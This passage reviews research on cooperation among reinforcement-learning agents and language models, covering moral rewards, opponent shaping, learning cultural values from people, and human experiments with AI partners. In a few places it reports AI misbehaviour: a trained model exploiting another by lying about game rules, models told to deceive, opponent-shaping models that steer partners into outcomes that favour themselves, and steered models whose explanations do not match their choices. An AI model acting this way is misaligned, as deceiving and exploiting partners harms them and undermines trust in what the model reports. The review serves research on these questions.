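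A fixed angle also lets a partner exploit an agent, because the agent gives the partner's points the same weight however the partner behaves. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* demonstrates this in Trust-and-Split, a game in which two language models repeatedly divide ten coins. In each round, each model has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the hands determine which model gets 10 points per coin and which gets 1. The models exchange messages, and then each requests a number of coins. If they request more than ten in total, each receives a share proportional to its request.

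Two models that always ask for everything average 27.5 points each per round. They would average 50 if they always gave all the coins to the one that valued them more. Models trained on the sum of both players' rewards, which is equivalent to an angle of 45 degrees, averaged 49.9 with each other. When they played models trained only on their own rewards, the models trained on the sum averaged 17.5 and the others averaged 50.6.

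An agent might avoid exploitation by changing the weights it gives to its own and its partner's rewards as it learns. *D3C* (2020) tested this in Coins. Its agents came close to the best possible joint score, but they switched between cooperation and defection. During one period of defection, both gave more weight to their own rewards. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) combines social value orientation with a preference for fairness. In principle, a fairness term could help prevent exploitation by giving an agent a reason to stop helping a partner who is already ahead.

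### Moral rewards

Researchers can also base rewards on moral theories, as Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) did in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents played 10,000 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 2 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the partner gets 1. The table shows the reward for each outcome, assuming the partner cooperated in the previous round.

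| Agent | Reward | Both cooperate | Only agent defects | Only partner defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | own payoff | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Utilitarian | own payoff + partner's payoff | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Rule-based | −5 for defecting if the partner cooperated last time, otherwise 0 | 0 | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| Equality | 1 − (difference between payoffs ÷ sum of payoffs) | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
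| Kindness | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The agents learned by Q-learning. An agent keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the long-run reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, which here is the pair of moves in the previous round. After receiving reward *R* and reaching state s′, it updates the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[R + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum is over the next actions a′. The learning rate α was 0.01 and the discount factor γ was 0.9. The agents began by acting at random and gradually came to choose the action with the highest estimate.

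The utilitarian, rule-based and kindness agents always cooperated with each other by the end of training. The selfish agent learned to defect against every partner and exploited these three in all 100 runs. Combining the equality and kindness rewards in equal parts did not prevent exploitation either.

The rewards in the table account for most of these results. A utilitarian agent gets 5 for cooperating with a defector and 4 for defecting, because its cooperation helps the partner more than it hurts the agent itself, so it accepts exploitation. An equality agent gets the same reward for mutual defection as for mutual cooperation. Two equality agents ended up defecting against each other in half the runs, although with longer training equality agents slowly moved towards cooperation.

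The rule-based agent always cooperates with a selfish partner, which is harder to explain. Its rule doesn't forbid defecting against a defector, and cooperating and defecting then both bring a reward of 0. All its estimates start at zero, so the estimates for these two actions should stay equal throughout training. The agent's cooperation therefore seems to come from how the program breaks ties, and a different tie-break could have produced an agent that defects in return.

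### Moral rewards for language models

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, used similar rewards to fine-tune Gemma2-2b-it, a small language model. The model read a payoff table and the previous moves, then answered "action1" or "action2". The prompt did not mention cooperation or the prisoner's dilemma. Each player received 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, that player received 4 and the other received 0. The model's partner was either a second model in training or a program playing tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move.

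The researchers compared four rewards: the model's own payoff, the sum of both payoffs, a penalty of 3 for defecting against a partner who had just cooperated, and the model's own payoff minus that penalty. Under the last reward, defecting against a steady cooperator earns 4 − 3 = 1 point, compared with 3 for cooperating. Any answer other than the two permitted actions earned −6.

Against tit-for-tat, the model trained on its own payoff learned to defect. The utilitarian model learned to cooperate, and the model trained only on the penalty almost never broke the rule. The model with the combined reward also learned to follow the rule but cooperated only about half the time overall.

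The selfish model's defection is surprising, because constant defection against tit-for-tat earns only 1 point per round after the first, while steady cooperation earns 3. A selfish player who plans ahead should cooperate. The training probably rewarded each answer mainly for its immediate payoff, so the result is weak evidence of how a more far-sighted selfish model would play.

Tennant and colleagues also tested whether moral rewards could reverse selfish training. They trained each model on its own payoffs for 500 episodes and then on either the utilitarian reward or the penalty for another 500. At the end of training, these models cooperated less than those trained only on moral rewards, but in later tests they behaved similarly. The researchers call this reversal "unlearning", meaning that the model's priorities changed, not that it lost knowledge.

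The models also played four other games against a random partner, with the actions renamed "action3" and "action4", to test whether their training transferred. The models trained on the penalty still almost never defected against a cooperator. The utilitarian model cooperated in nearly every case, even in a game where defection could give the players a higher joint payoff, so it had learned to cooperate rather than to maximise the joint payoff.

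The rule-based result is also weaker evidence of a moral principle than it seems. A model that copies its partner's last move will never defect against someone who has just cooperated, so it can follow the rule in any of these games without understanding the payoffs. The models also seem to have learned partly how to respond to particular words. Their behaviour changed when the researchers swapped the meanings of the original action names, and they tended to repeat their usual pattern in unrelated prompts that used the same names but had no payoff table.

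The two rewards also need different information. A utilitarian reward requires both players' payoffs, which may be hard to know outside a game. The rule requires only the partner's last move, but somebody has to decide what counts as cooperating, which is much less obvious in Coins or the kitchen game.

### Learning that anticipates the partner's learning

An agent can also learn to cooperate while pursuing only its own score, if it accounts for its partner's learning. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) introduced a method for this called LOLA. An ordinary learner changes its policy settings, θ₁, to increase its expected long-run reward, V₁(θ₁, θ₂), where θ₂ denotes the partner's policy settings. A LOLA agent changes θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the change it expects the partner to make in the next learning step.

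This gives the agent a reason to reciprocate. If it matches its partner's greed or restraint, the partner will learn to show restraint, which benefits the agent. LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but the computation the method requires grows with the square of the number of parameters, so it is impractical for large models.

Later methods improved results in Coins. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) introduced POLA, whose agents took a larger share of coins in their own colour than LOLA agents. POLA agents averaged −0.03 points per step against a partner who took everything, close to the best possible score of zero. *LOQA* (2024) reports a similar −0.05 after two hours of training instead of eight.

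Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) simplified the approach in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the agent's average in that situation. Ordinary training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's advantage at step *t*, A₁(t), with:

A₁(t) + βγ × S × A₂(t)

A₂(t) is the partner's advantage, β is the weight of the extra term, and *S* is the sum of the agent's own past advantages, with older ones counting for less.

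Suppose leaving a coin has an advantage of −0.5 for the agent and 1.5 for the partner, with β = 1 and γ = 0.9. If things have been going well for the agent, so that *S* is 0.9, the new value is −0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 0.7, and training makes leaving the coin more likely. If things have been going badly and *S* is −0.9, the value is about −1.7, and training makes leaving it less likely. The agent therefore learns to help the partner after good treatment and withhold help after bad treatment.

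In Coins, Duque and colleagues' agents cooperated with each other and with partners who always cooperated, and greedy partners did not exploit them. The agents performed about as well as LOQA, so the main advance was a simpler method that works in more complex games. The paper also proves that the method's extra term has no effect once both agents are playing equilibrium strategies. This is a weakness because constant mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so the term cannot move a pair out of it once they have settled into it.

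In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, models from several families became greedy after ordinary training on their own rewards. In the game Trust-and-Split, they told each other the truth about their hands but still asked for all the coins. The paper then applied Advantage Alignment to a language model with 7 billion parameters. The table shows average points per round in Trust-and-Split after Advantage Alignment.

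| Partner | Trained model | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| Another model trained in the same way | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Model trained on its own reward | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Model trained on the sum of rewards | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The trained models defended themselves much better than those trained on the sum of rewards, although they also took some advantage of unconditional cooperators. A new model learned to cooperate when it was trained to earn as much as possible against one of the trained models. The new model learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model with no such training, sometimes by lying about which hand wins.

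However, the method was not reliable. Two of eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three runs with a model from another family failed, producing malformed output. Training also requires access to the partner's rewards, although the finished model does not.

The ability to influence a partner's learning does not make a model cooperative. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) trained language models to influence how other models learned. In some games, the trained models led their partners to cooperate, but in others, including a repeated prisoner's dilemma, they steered their partners towards outcomes that favoured themselves.

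### Reading the partner's code and meeting varied partners

Language models can also adapt to each other in Coins without being retrained. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had two copies of Kimi-K2 write programs to play the game for them. After each game, the models could read each other's code and write new programs. Some had instructions to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting the partner, and some to use deception where it helped.

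The deceptive models attempted the most exploitation but did not score much more than their partners. Models told to avoid exploitation relied heavily on countermeasures and sometimes copied the partner's strategy. Being able to inspect the code probably made deception harder, so these results may not carry over to games where players see only each other's moves.

Tests that pair a model only with itself cannot show whether other players could exploit it. *VS-Bench* (2025) pairs models that can process images with themselves in Coins, then compares their scores with those of random players and of players who always head for their own coins. A model that never takes its partner's coins, whatever the partner does, could score very well on this test but badly against a greedy partner.

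Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found a simpler way to produce cooperation (*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*). Their agents played the prisoner's dilemma for 100 rounds at a time. Half of these games were against another learning agent, and half were against a program with a randomly chosen strategy, defined by its chance of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of a round. The agents did not know which kind of partner they had, so they had to work it out during the game.

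These agents learned to cooperate with each other. They defected if the researchers removed the random programs or told them which partner they were facing. Weis and colleagues explain the result in three steps, each of which they tested separately:

1. Varied partners teach an agent to adapt its play within a game.
2. A second agent can exploit this by making cooperation the first agent's best response while keeping a larger share of the points for itself.
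3. When two agents both try to exploit each other in this way, each pushes the other towards cooperation.

The agents receive no reward for their partner's points, so they cooperate entirely out of self-interest. The method also works without predicting how the partner's settings will change. But Weis and colleagues tested it only in the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating is a single action. In Coins, an agent would also have to infer from its partner's movements whether the partner was showing restraint or was too far away to take the coin.

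### Learning values from people

All these methods require someone to decide what the agent should value. Oliveira and colleagues instead tried to learn these values from people. They argue that no single moral code suits every culture, so artificial agents should learn local values by observation, as children do.

The researchers recruited 300 people in the United States; 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. They expected the Latino participants to share more, because earlier research describes Latino culture as more collectivist. Everyone played three one-minute rounds of the kitchen game with a simulated partner. In the first and third rounds, participants had the easier left-hand side. In the second, they had the harder side, and the simulated partner left onions for a randomly chosen half of the participants.

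In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. This difference was statistically significant, but it was less than half a standard deviation, so the groups overlapped considerably. The difference in the third round was not significant.

Participants who had received help in the second round roughly doubled their sharing in the third, while those who had not showed no significant change. Both groups had experienced the harder side, so that alone cannot explain the increase. The participants who were helped may have been reciprocating, or they may have learned how to help by seeing their partner leave onions on the green square.

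The score also has the weakness of favouring slow cooks, because it divides onions shared by soups delivered. If two cooks each share one onion, the one who delivers fewer soups gets the higher score.

### How inverse reinforcement learning recovered a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning is a way to find a reward that would explain observed behaviour. Oliveira and colleagues used only recordings from the first round. Each recording began when a participant picked up an onion and ended when they put it in their own pot or on the green square. Of the 2,958 recordings, 476 ended with the participant sharing the onion.

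The researchers described each moment by 18 numbers, such as the chef's position, whether there was an onion on the green square and whether the other chef had an onion. A small neural network turned these numbers into a reward. Training repeated the following steps:

1. Start with a provisional reward function.
2. Use ordinary reinforcement learning to train an agent to maximise that reward.
3. Calculate how often the agent is likely to be in each state.
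4. Subtract this from how often the participants were in that state.
5. Raise the reward for states that participants visited more than the agent, and lower it for those they visited less.

For example, if an onion is on the green square 16% of the time in the human recordings but only 5% of the time in the agent's play, the difference is 0.11, and the reward for those states goes up. The next agent will then share more. The aim is to train an agent that behaves like the participants.

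The researchers trained one reward function for each group and two more for comparison, one on recordings that ended in sharing and one on the rest. As expected, the function from Latino participants favoured sharing more than the one from White participants, and both fell between the two comparison functions. On a scale where having onions in one's own pot was worth 1, the other chef having an onion was worth 0.27 for the Latino group and 0.08 for the White group.

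These values differ by a factor of more than three, while the groups' sharing differed by a factor of about 1.7, so the values do not directly measure how much more one group cared. The method also treats behaviour as the pursuit of a reward, so it cannot distinguish a participant who never noticed the green square from one who saw the chance to help and did not value it.

### Testing transfer

A program that copied people's moves would also reproduce each group's average, but Oliveira and colleagues wanted reward functions because an agent can use them in situations that nobody has demonstrated. They first tested the functions in six new kitchen layouts. Helping took fewer steps than cooking in three of them, more steps in two, and about the same number in one. Without further training, the Latino group's function favoured sharing more than the other group's function did in every layout.

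The second test was a simulated donation problem. At each of 100 steps, an agent either kept its money or gave 1 unit to a poorer partner. Both had expenses at every step, but the agent received a much larger periodic income. The researchers manually matched "other agent has onion" to "other agent has the resource" and "onions in pot" to "I have the resource". At each step, the agent received 1 point if it had money, plus 0.27 or 0.08 points if the partner did, and lost 1 point if its own balance reached zero.

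The agent therefore loses 2 points if it runs out of money for one step. An agent with a weight of 0.27 should accept up to a 13.5% chance of running out itself to keep its partner from running out for that step, but an agent with a weight of 0.08 should accept only up to 4%. As expected, the agent with the higher weight donated more. Both agents tended to donate when they had plenty and their partner had little.

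This shows that the agents can apply the weights to a new problem, but the researchers themselves decided that an onion corresponds to money, which was the hard part of the transfer. Nobody has shown that the people who shared more onions would also donate more. Oliveira and colleagues suggest testing this, and say that a mismatch would mean the agents did not reflect the culture they had learned from.

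### Are these cultural values?

The groups differed by an average of one onion for every ten soups, in a single minute of a single game, which is weak evidence about a culture's values. One minute of help from a partner doubled people's sharing, a bigger change than the difference between the groups. Participants earned the same pay however many soups they delivered, so sharing lost them only points. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that this may have exaggerated the difference between the groups.

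The groups also differed in gender balance. Women made up 78% of the White group but only 52% of the Latino group, and men shared more than women in the first round. According to the researchers, the effect of gender was twice as large as that of cultural group. The difference between the cultural groups remained significant after they adjusted for age, gender and political orientation. But they trained the reward functions on the unadjusted recordings, so part of the gap between 0.27 and 0.08 may reflect gender. The same procedure could have produced a "male" and a "female" agent, perhaps with a larger gap.

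Oliveira and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept and list several other limits. They studied only two groups and one kind of behaviour, and did not ask participants about their beliefs or intentions. They chose the features by hand for this game, which offered one obvious way to help. They also cite research in which Maasai men played a trust game differently when the experimenter described it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. Even within one culture, then, behaviour in a game can depend on how people understand it.

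They also warn that an agent that learns from a community may learn its prejudices, and that someone could use an agent to imitate a person's culture and gain their trust. They suggest filtering what such agents learn and do, but someone must then decide which local values are acceptable. This brings back part of the problem that learning from observation was meant to avoid.

The experiment supports the narrower claim that inverse reinforcement learning can detect a difference in average behaviour between two groups of players. Researchers could estimate how much of the difference in weights is noise by dividing each group at random and training an agent on each half. If two halves of the same group produced weights as far apart as 0.08 and 0.27, the gap between the groups would be weak evidence of a cultural difference.

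## Testing artificial players with human partners and in moral dilemmas

People may still dislike or exploit an agent that cooperates with copies of itself, so McKee and colleagues had 501 people play one-minute rounds of Coins with four of the agents they had trained. Two agents were selfish, with a social value orientation of 0 degrees, and two were prosocial, at 45 degrees. One agent of each kind was steady, and the other was erratic because the researchers overrode half of its chosen actions.

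### Warmth and competence in Coins

In the first experiment, 101 people each played 12 rounds, three with each agent, for 10 cents a point. After each round, they rated how warm, well-intentioned, competent and intelligent the agent seemed. McKee and colleagues combined the first two ratings into a measure of warmth and the other two into a measure of competence. After every second round, participants also said which of their last two partners they preferred. Another 99 people did the same in a second experiment, which used the raised payoffs that removed losses.

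In the third experiment, 301 people each played one round with one agent and rated it. They then chose whether to play a final paid round with the same agent or alone. This choice is better evidence than a stated preference because it had consequences for the participants.

In all three experiments, people rated the prosocial agents as warmer and the steady agents as more competent. The table gives the odds ratios for favouring a partner with a higher rating.

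| Experiment | What participants decided | Warmth | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | which of two partners they preferred | 2.23 | 0.78 |
| Second | which of two partners they preferred | 2.63 | 0.81 |
| Third | whether to keep the partner or play alone | 2.10 | no significant effect |

An odds ratio of 2.10 means that a participant with a 50% chance of keeping a partner would have a 68% chance if they rated that partner one point warmer.

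McKee and colleagues had not expected people to prefer less competent partners, but the rules of Coins may explain the preference. A skilled selfish partner takes more of the participant's coins than a clumsy one, and participants did prefer the erratic selfish agent to the steady one. A clumsy prosocial partner leaves more of its own coins for the participant to take. One participant admitted to stealing from such a partner "because it was easy" and felt bad about it. People might prefer competent partners in a game where both players gain from competence.

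The ratings also predicted the choice to keep a partner better than the participant's own score did. On a measure of fit that runs from 0 to 1, the ratings reached 0.24 and the score 0.10. A score from one minute of play is a poor guide to what a partner is worth, because only about 18 coins appear and the score depends heavily on luck and on the participant's own speed. Participants who had watched a partner walk past their coins could judge the next round better from that than from the score. The result therefore doesn't show that people put warmth before money.

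Participants also had a selfish reason to keep a warm partner, because the third experiment used the raised payoffs, under which a participant earns 2 points whenever the partner collects a coin of the partner's own colour. Paying a fixed amount for the final round would have removed this reason and shown more clearly which partner people liked playing with.

The participants' comments suggest that they cared about more than money. Some felt guilty about taking coins from the prosocial agents. Others were angry with the selfish ones, and one wrote that they wanted to erase the program. McKee and colleagues point out that the guilt conflicts with an earlier claim that people are keen to exploit a benevolent AI.

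### Talking to an artificial partner

Unlike the agents in Coins, language models can make promises. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) tested whether conversation helps people cooperate with GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI. The 234 participants, at two British universities, each played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In each round, both players earned 30 points if they both cooperated and 17 if they both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 37 and the other earned nothing. After every round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing. Participants knew whether their partner was a chatbot or another participant.

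| Partner | Conversation | How often people cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | none | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | before the first round of each game | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | before every round | 85% |
| Another participant | before every round | 76% |

A single conversation at the start of each game produced nearly all of chat's effect. It worked by changing what people did. They opened with cooperation 58% of the time without chat and about 90% with it, while GPT-5.2 did so in roughly nine games out of ten or more, with or without chat.

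Participants had a selfish reason to cooperate. Without chat, GPT-5.2 played almost exactly like tit-for-tat, and games lasted five rounds on average. Against a tit-for-tat partner, steady cooperation over five rounds earns 5 × 30 = 150 points, while constant defection earns 37 + 4 × 17 = 105. At 8 pence a point, a constant defector would earn £3.60 less in the one game that counts for payment. Many participants who defected were therefore losing money, probably because they did not expect the model to cooperate, and a short conversation changed their minds. The rise to 84% is good evidence that people believed the model, but much weaker evidence that they cared about its score.

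Two features of the design weaken the comparison between human and artificial partners. Anwar and Georgalos held the sessions with GPT-5.2 and chat in Lancaster, but ran out of participants there and moved the other sessions to Birmingham. To allow for the model's delays, they also gave people two minutes for each conversation with it, compared with 40 seconds for each conversation with another person. These differences could hardly explain a rise of 35 percentage points, but they might explain some of the gap between 85% and 76%. That gap was only borderline significant (p = 0.051) and shrank to 3 points in the last three games.

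### Unconditional cooperation and empty threats

Anwar and Georgalos also estimated which strategies people used. They assumed that each person follows one of six simple rules, with occasional mistakes, and calculated the mix of rules that best fits everyone's choices. When people could talk before every round, the estimates were:

| Strategy | With another person | With GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 40% | 0% |
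| Always cooperate | 15% | 40% |
| Defect forever after one defection | 28% | 12% |
| Other strategies | 18% | 47% |

On these figures, people reciprocated with other people but tended to cooperate unconditionally with the AI. The difference in tit-for-tat was highly significant, but the difference in unconditional cooperation was not quite significant (p = 0.062).

Anwar and Georgalos acknowledge that most of these strategies look identical until somebody defects. With GPT-5.2 as the partner and chat before every round, only 16% of rounds came after a defection. The person was the first to defect in 95% of the games in which cooperation broke down. Most of the evidence for distinguishing the strategies therefore comes from what people did after breaking cooperation themselves. Someone who defects once and then keeps cooperating while the model retaliates would look like an unconditional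 cooperator, but may only be trying to make amends. A better test would have the model defect without provocation and record how people respond.

Anwar and Georgalos also report that participants almost always kept their promises to cooperate but carried out only half of their threats to punish. This finding is mainly about GPT-5.2, because the model made nearly all the threats. Anwar and Georgalos counted everything a player typed before a decision as one statement. By this count, about a third of the statements in the every-round chats with the model contained a threat, but only 1.6% of people's own statements did. The model also made nearly all the promises that depended on the partner's cooperation. People seldom set out rules of this kind, and when they talked to each other, their messages had a median length of two words.

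### Do people cooperate less with machines?

Several earlier experiments found that people cooperate less with machines than with other people, which researchers call the machine penalty. Anwar and Georgalos describe a 2021 study by Karpus and colleagues in which people expected an AI partner to be as cooperative as a human one, but cooperated with it less and felt less guilt about exploiting it. The penalty is clearest in one-shot games without communication. In 2018, Crandall and colleagues found that even pre-programmed remarks roughly doubled mutual cooperation, so that pairs of people and machines cooperated as much as pairs of people.

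The experiment with GPT-5.2 fits this earlier work better than the headline result suggests. Participants played with each other only in the version with chat, where the penalty should be smallest, so the experiment cannot show whether the penalty would have appeared without chat. Anwar and Georgalos compare the 49% cooperation rate with GPT-5.2 without chat to the 26% that Dvorak and Fehrler found in a similar experiment between people. But in Dvorak and Fehrler's experiment, the computer misreported one action in ten and paid players according to the misreported action, which made cooperation riskier.

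In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) looked for a penalty in groups. Each group had three people and a simple program, which the researchers described to some groups as a human and to others as an AI. In each of ten rounds, every player received 100 tokens and decided how many to put into a shared fund. The computer multiplied the fund by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four players, so a player got back only 0.375 tokens for each token they contributed. The program always contributed everything, always contributed nothing, or matched the group's average from the previous round.

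Across 236 participants, labelling the fourth player as a human or an AI made almost no difference to contributions. In both conditions, average contributions started at 40 to 50 tokens and fell to between 30 and 40. The estimated difference was 0.4 tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from about −3.8 to 3.0. Participants in both conditions also cooperated about equally in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma afterwards. Nearly a fifth of participants doubted what the researchers had told them about the group, but excluding them did not change the conclusion.

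However, the program's strategy made no significant difference either. People's contributions barely changed, even though a program that contributed everything earned each participant 37.5 tokens more per round than one that contributed nothing. Participants saw only the group's total, so they could not tell who had been generous. If they did not respond to the fourth player's behaviour, there was little reason to expect them to respond to whether it was a person or a program. The margin of error is probably also too narrow, because the analysis treats participants as independent even though they played in about 80 groups whose members influenced each other.

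Mutzner and colleagues limit their claim to anonymous groups with this kind of feedback. They contrast their result with a 2025 study by Makovi and colleagues, which found a penalty when people believed all their partners were machines. That penalty disappeared only when participants could both reward and punish. A two-player real-time game is closer to Makovi and colleagues' situation, since the player has only one partner and can see everything that partner does.

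### Language models in moral dilemmas

Researchers can also study the language model's choices instead of the person's. Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, had nine models play repeated prisoner's dilemmas and two-player public goods games, in which players contribute to a shared fund. Besides a neutral version, each game came with three stories that gave the model a moral reason to cooperate:

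- **Contract:** two business partners have agreed to report their earnings truthfully and pool them.
- **Privacy:** two rival AI companies can gain an advantage by violating their users' privacy, or pay less than their share towards protecting it.
- **Green production:** two rival manufacturers of a household cleaner can save money at the expense of the environment.

The other player either always cooperated or always defected. In half the games, play ended early if the model's payoff fell below a threshold. The prompts gave the models no explicit goal. Backmann and colleagues scored each model by how often it cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and what share of its money it contributed in the public goods game.

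| Model | Neutral version | Moral stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 48.7% |
| o3-mini | 20.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.8% | 30.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.6% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0% | 7.9% |

All nine models cooperated more when the story had a moral side, much as some people did when the buttons read "I cooperate" and "I cheat". They cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma than in the public goods game, and less when a low payoff could end the game. Rewording the prompts changed the scores of the two models that the researchers checked by only about 2 percentage points on average. Newer models have since replaced all nine, so the ranking is of little use today, but the effects of the situation are still worth testing.

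Most models did best in the contract story and worst in the privacy story. This order is morally odd, because a broken contract harms only the other player, while the other two stories involve harm to users or the environment. Backmann and colleagues suggest that the relationship between the players matters, since they are partners in the contract story and competitors in the other two. If that is right, the models were responding more to their relationship with the other player than to the harm they might cause.

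The payoffs make it harder to compare a model's behaviour against different opponents. Suppose that 100 new users arrive in a normal month of the privacy story. If both companies respect privacy, they get 50 users each. If only one violates it, that company gets 75 and the other gets 25. If both violate it, the scandal leaves them with 30 each. Respecting privacy therefore loses a company 25 users if its rival also respects it, but only 5 if its rival violates it. A model that put a fixed value on privacy should be more willing to respect it when its rival does not. If a model is less willing, it is responding to the rival's conduct, even though respecting privacy would lose it fewer users.

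Of the models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet responded most clearly to its opponent. The opponent's behaviour predicted its score better than the type of game, the story or the threat of an early end did.

The study also reports each model's payoff score, but this adds almost no information. Defecting always earns more against an opponent whose moves are fixed, so the payoff score is close to 100 minus the moral score. GPT-4o-mini, for example, scored 76.3 for morality and 24.4 for payoff. The models were not told that their opponents would never react to their moves, so some of their cooperation may have been an attempt to build a profitable relationship.

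### Changing a model's generosity from the inside

Tennant and colleagues changed how models treat a partner by training them on moral rewards. Researchers can also change a model's behaviour while it runs, by altering the internal activity that produces its answers. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, did this with Qwen 2.5-7B, a small language model, in four steps:

1. They gave the model 50 moral dilemmas, with instructions to respond either altruistically or selfishly.
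2. They recorded its activity, a long list of numbers, at the twentieth of its 28 layers and averaged it over each response.
3. They subtracted the average for the selfish responses from the average for the altruistic ones. The result, *x*, is a direction in the model's activity that goes with altruism.
4. While the model played a game, they replaced its activity *a* at that layer with *a* + β*x*, where β sets the strength of the change.

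In a dictator game, the model gave away an average of $15 out of $100 when β was 0 and $55 when β was 3. It also offered more in an ultimatum game and in a game about compensating someone for an earlier loss. The prompt did not change, so the model was not just following a new instruction to be generous.

The method did not work well for making the model more selfish. Setting β slightly below zero had a small effect, but values below −2 made the model offer more money again in the dictator and ultimatum games. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may not be the opposite of altruism inside the model. With large changes in either direction, the model's answers also sometimes switched between English and Chinese or gave reasons that did not match the final choice.

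The model's written answers did not always match its behaviour. In the compensation game, another language model rated the answers for altruism. Those ratings tripled as β rose from 0 to 5, while the money offered rose by only half. The mismatch was even larger when Sun and Zhang repeated the procedure for forgiveness. In a game about a partner who had betrayed the model's trust, stronger steering produced more talk of rebuilding confidence but smaller payments, of around $30. These mismatches are a good reason to judge models by their moves in games as well as by their explanations.

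Sun and Zhang also found a partly separate direction for what the model expects from others. Changing it altered the model's predictions of its partner's generosity more than changing the model's own altruism did. Researchers could use this to tell selfishness from low expectations of the partner, by trying to raise a model's expectations without changing its generosity and seeing whether it begins to cooperate. So far, the evidence comes from one small model playing one-shot games.

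### What a typed choice leaves untested

In these text games, a model picks from a list of options with stated consequences, so it does not have to notice that somebody needs help or work out how to provide it. In the moral stories, the prompt also makes clear which option is honest or harmless. A chef in the kitchen game gets no such guidance. A model that always reports its earnings truthfully might still walk past the green square because it has not noticed the partner's empty hands or cannot plan the route.

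It is also unclear what a model gives up by acting morally. The players in Coins and in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment earned real money, so cooperating with a defector cost them money. The models in Backmann and colleagues' games received points that they could not spend and were not told to collect. A low moral score may therefore reflect the role that the prompt implied. For example, a prompt about running a company might have led a model to maximise profit as part of that role. Running the same games with different stated goals would test this.

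Finally, a text game waits for the model's answer. In a real-time game, the partner keeps moving while the model thinks.

### Slow thinkers in fast games

Language models write in short pieces of text called tokens, and a model that reasons before it acts may write thousands of them. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) measured about 0.047 seconds per token for models from the company DeepSeek. At that speed, 8,000 tokens of reasoning take more than six minutes.

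To study the effect of such delays, Wen and colleagues built versions of *Overcooked* and two other games that move on at a fixed pace whether or not the model has answered. If it hasn't, its chef stands still. They compared a fast model that gave a short answer at every step, a slower model that planned at length, and AgileThinker, which ran both at once and let the fast model read the slow one's unfinished reasoning.

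They then tested all three in real time, with six minutes between steps. In *Overcooked*, on a scale where 1 is the best result they observed, the fast player scored 0.57, the slow player scored 0.00 and AgileThinker scored 0.89. Combining quick reactions with longer planning clearly helped. But the experiment was far from live play with a person. A full game of 100 steps would take ten hours at this pace, and the partner was a script that chose at random between putting onions in a pot and leaving them on a counter.

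In *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a version of *Overcooked* in which two chefs make burgers and lose points for missed orders. The game advanced one step every quarter of a second, a pace that suits people. In a one-player test, language models choosing every action themselves all did worse than a program following fixed, hand-written rules.

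Zhang and colleagues' solution, DPT-Agent, uses such a program for moment-to-moment play while the language model works in the background. The model tries to infer the partner's habits, reviews what has gone well or badly, and writes short pieces of code that adjust the rules. The table compares DPT-Agent with ReAct, a common method in which a model reasons and then acts, when each was paired with a scripted chef. The ReAct version could also use code to issue its instructions.

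| Model | Score with ReAct | Score with DPT-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, longest reasoning | −43 | 55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21 | 74 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −7 | 53 |
| GPT-4o | 36 | 40 |

The gain was especially large for o3-mini at its longest reasoning setting. The model is capable when it has enough time, but with ReAct it contributed nothing to the orders and the pair lost points.

Zhang and colleagues then had students play two-minute games with four versions of the agent, all using GPT-4o-mini, and analysed data from 68 of them. Half the students played in one kitchen and half in another. This time, the ReAct version also had hand-written rules to keep it moving. DPT-Agent still scored highest, averaging 112 and 161 in the two kitchens, compared with 99 and 115 for ReAct.

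It is less certain that inferring the partner's habits helped. Without that part, DPT-Agent scored 103 and 152. These scores differ from the full version's by only eight or nine points, which is small when each average has a standard error of five to eight. As in Coins, people's preferences did not simply follow the score. In the second kitchen, students preferred the version that did not try to infer their habits. Zhang and colleagues think this may be because that version did more of the work.

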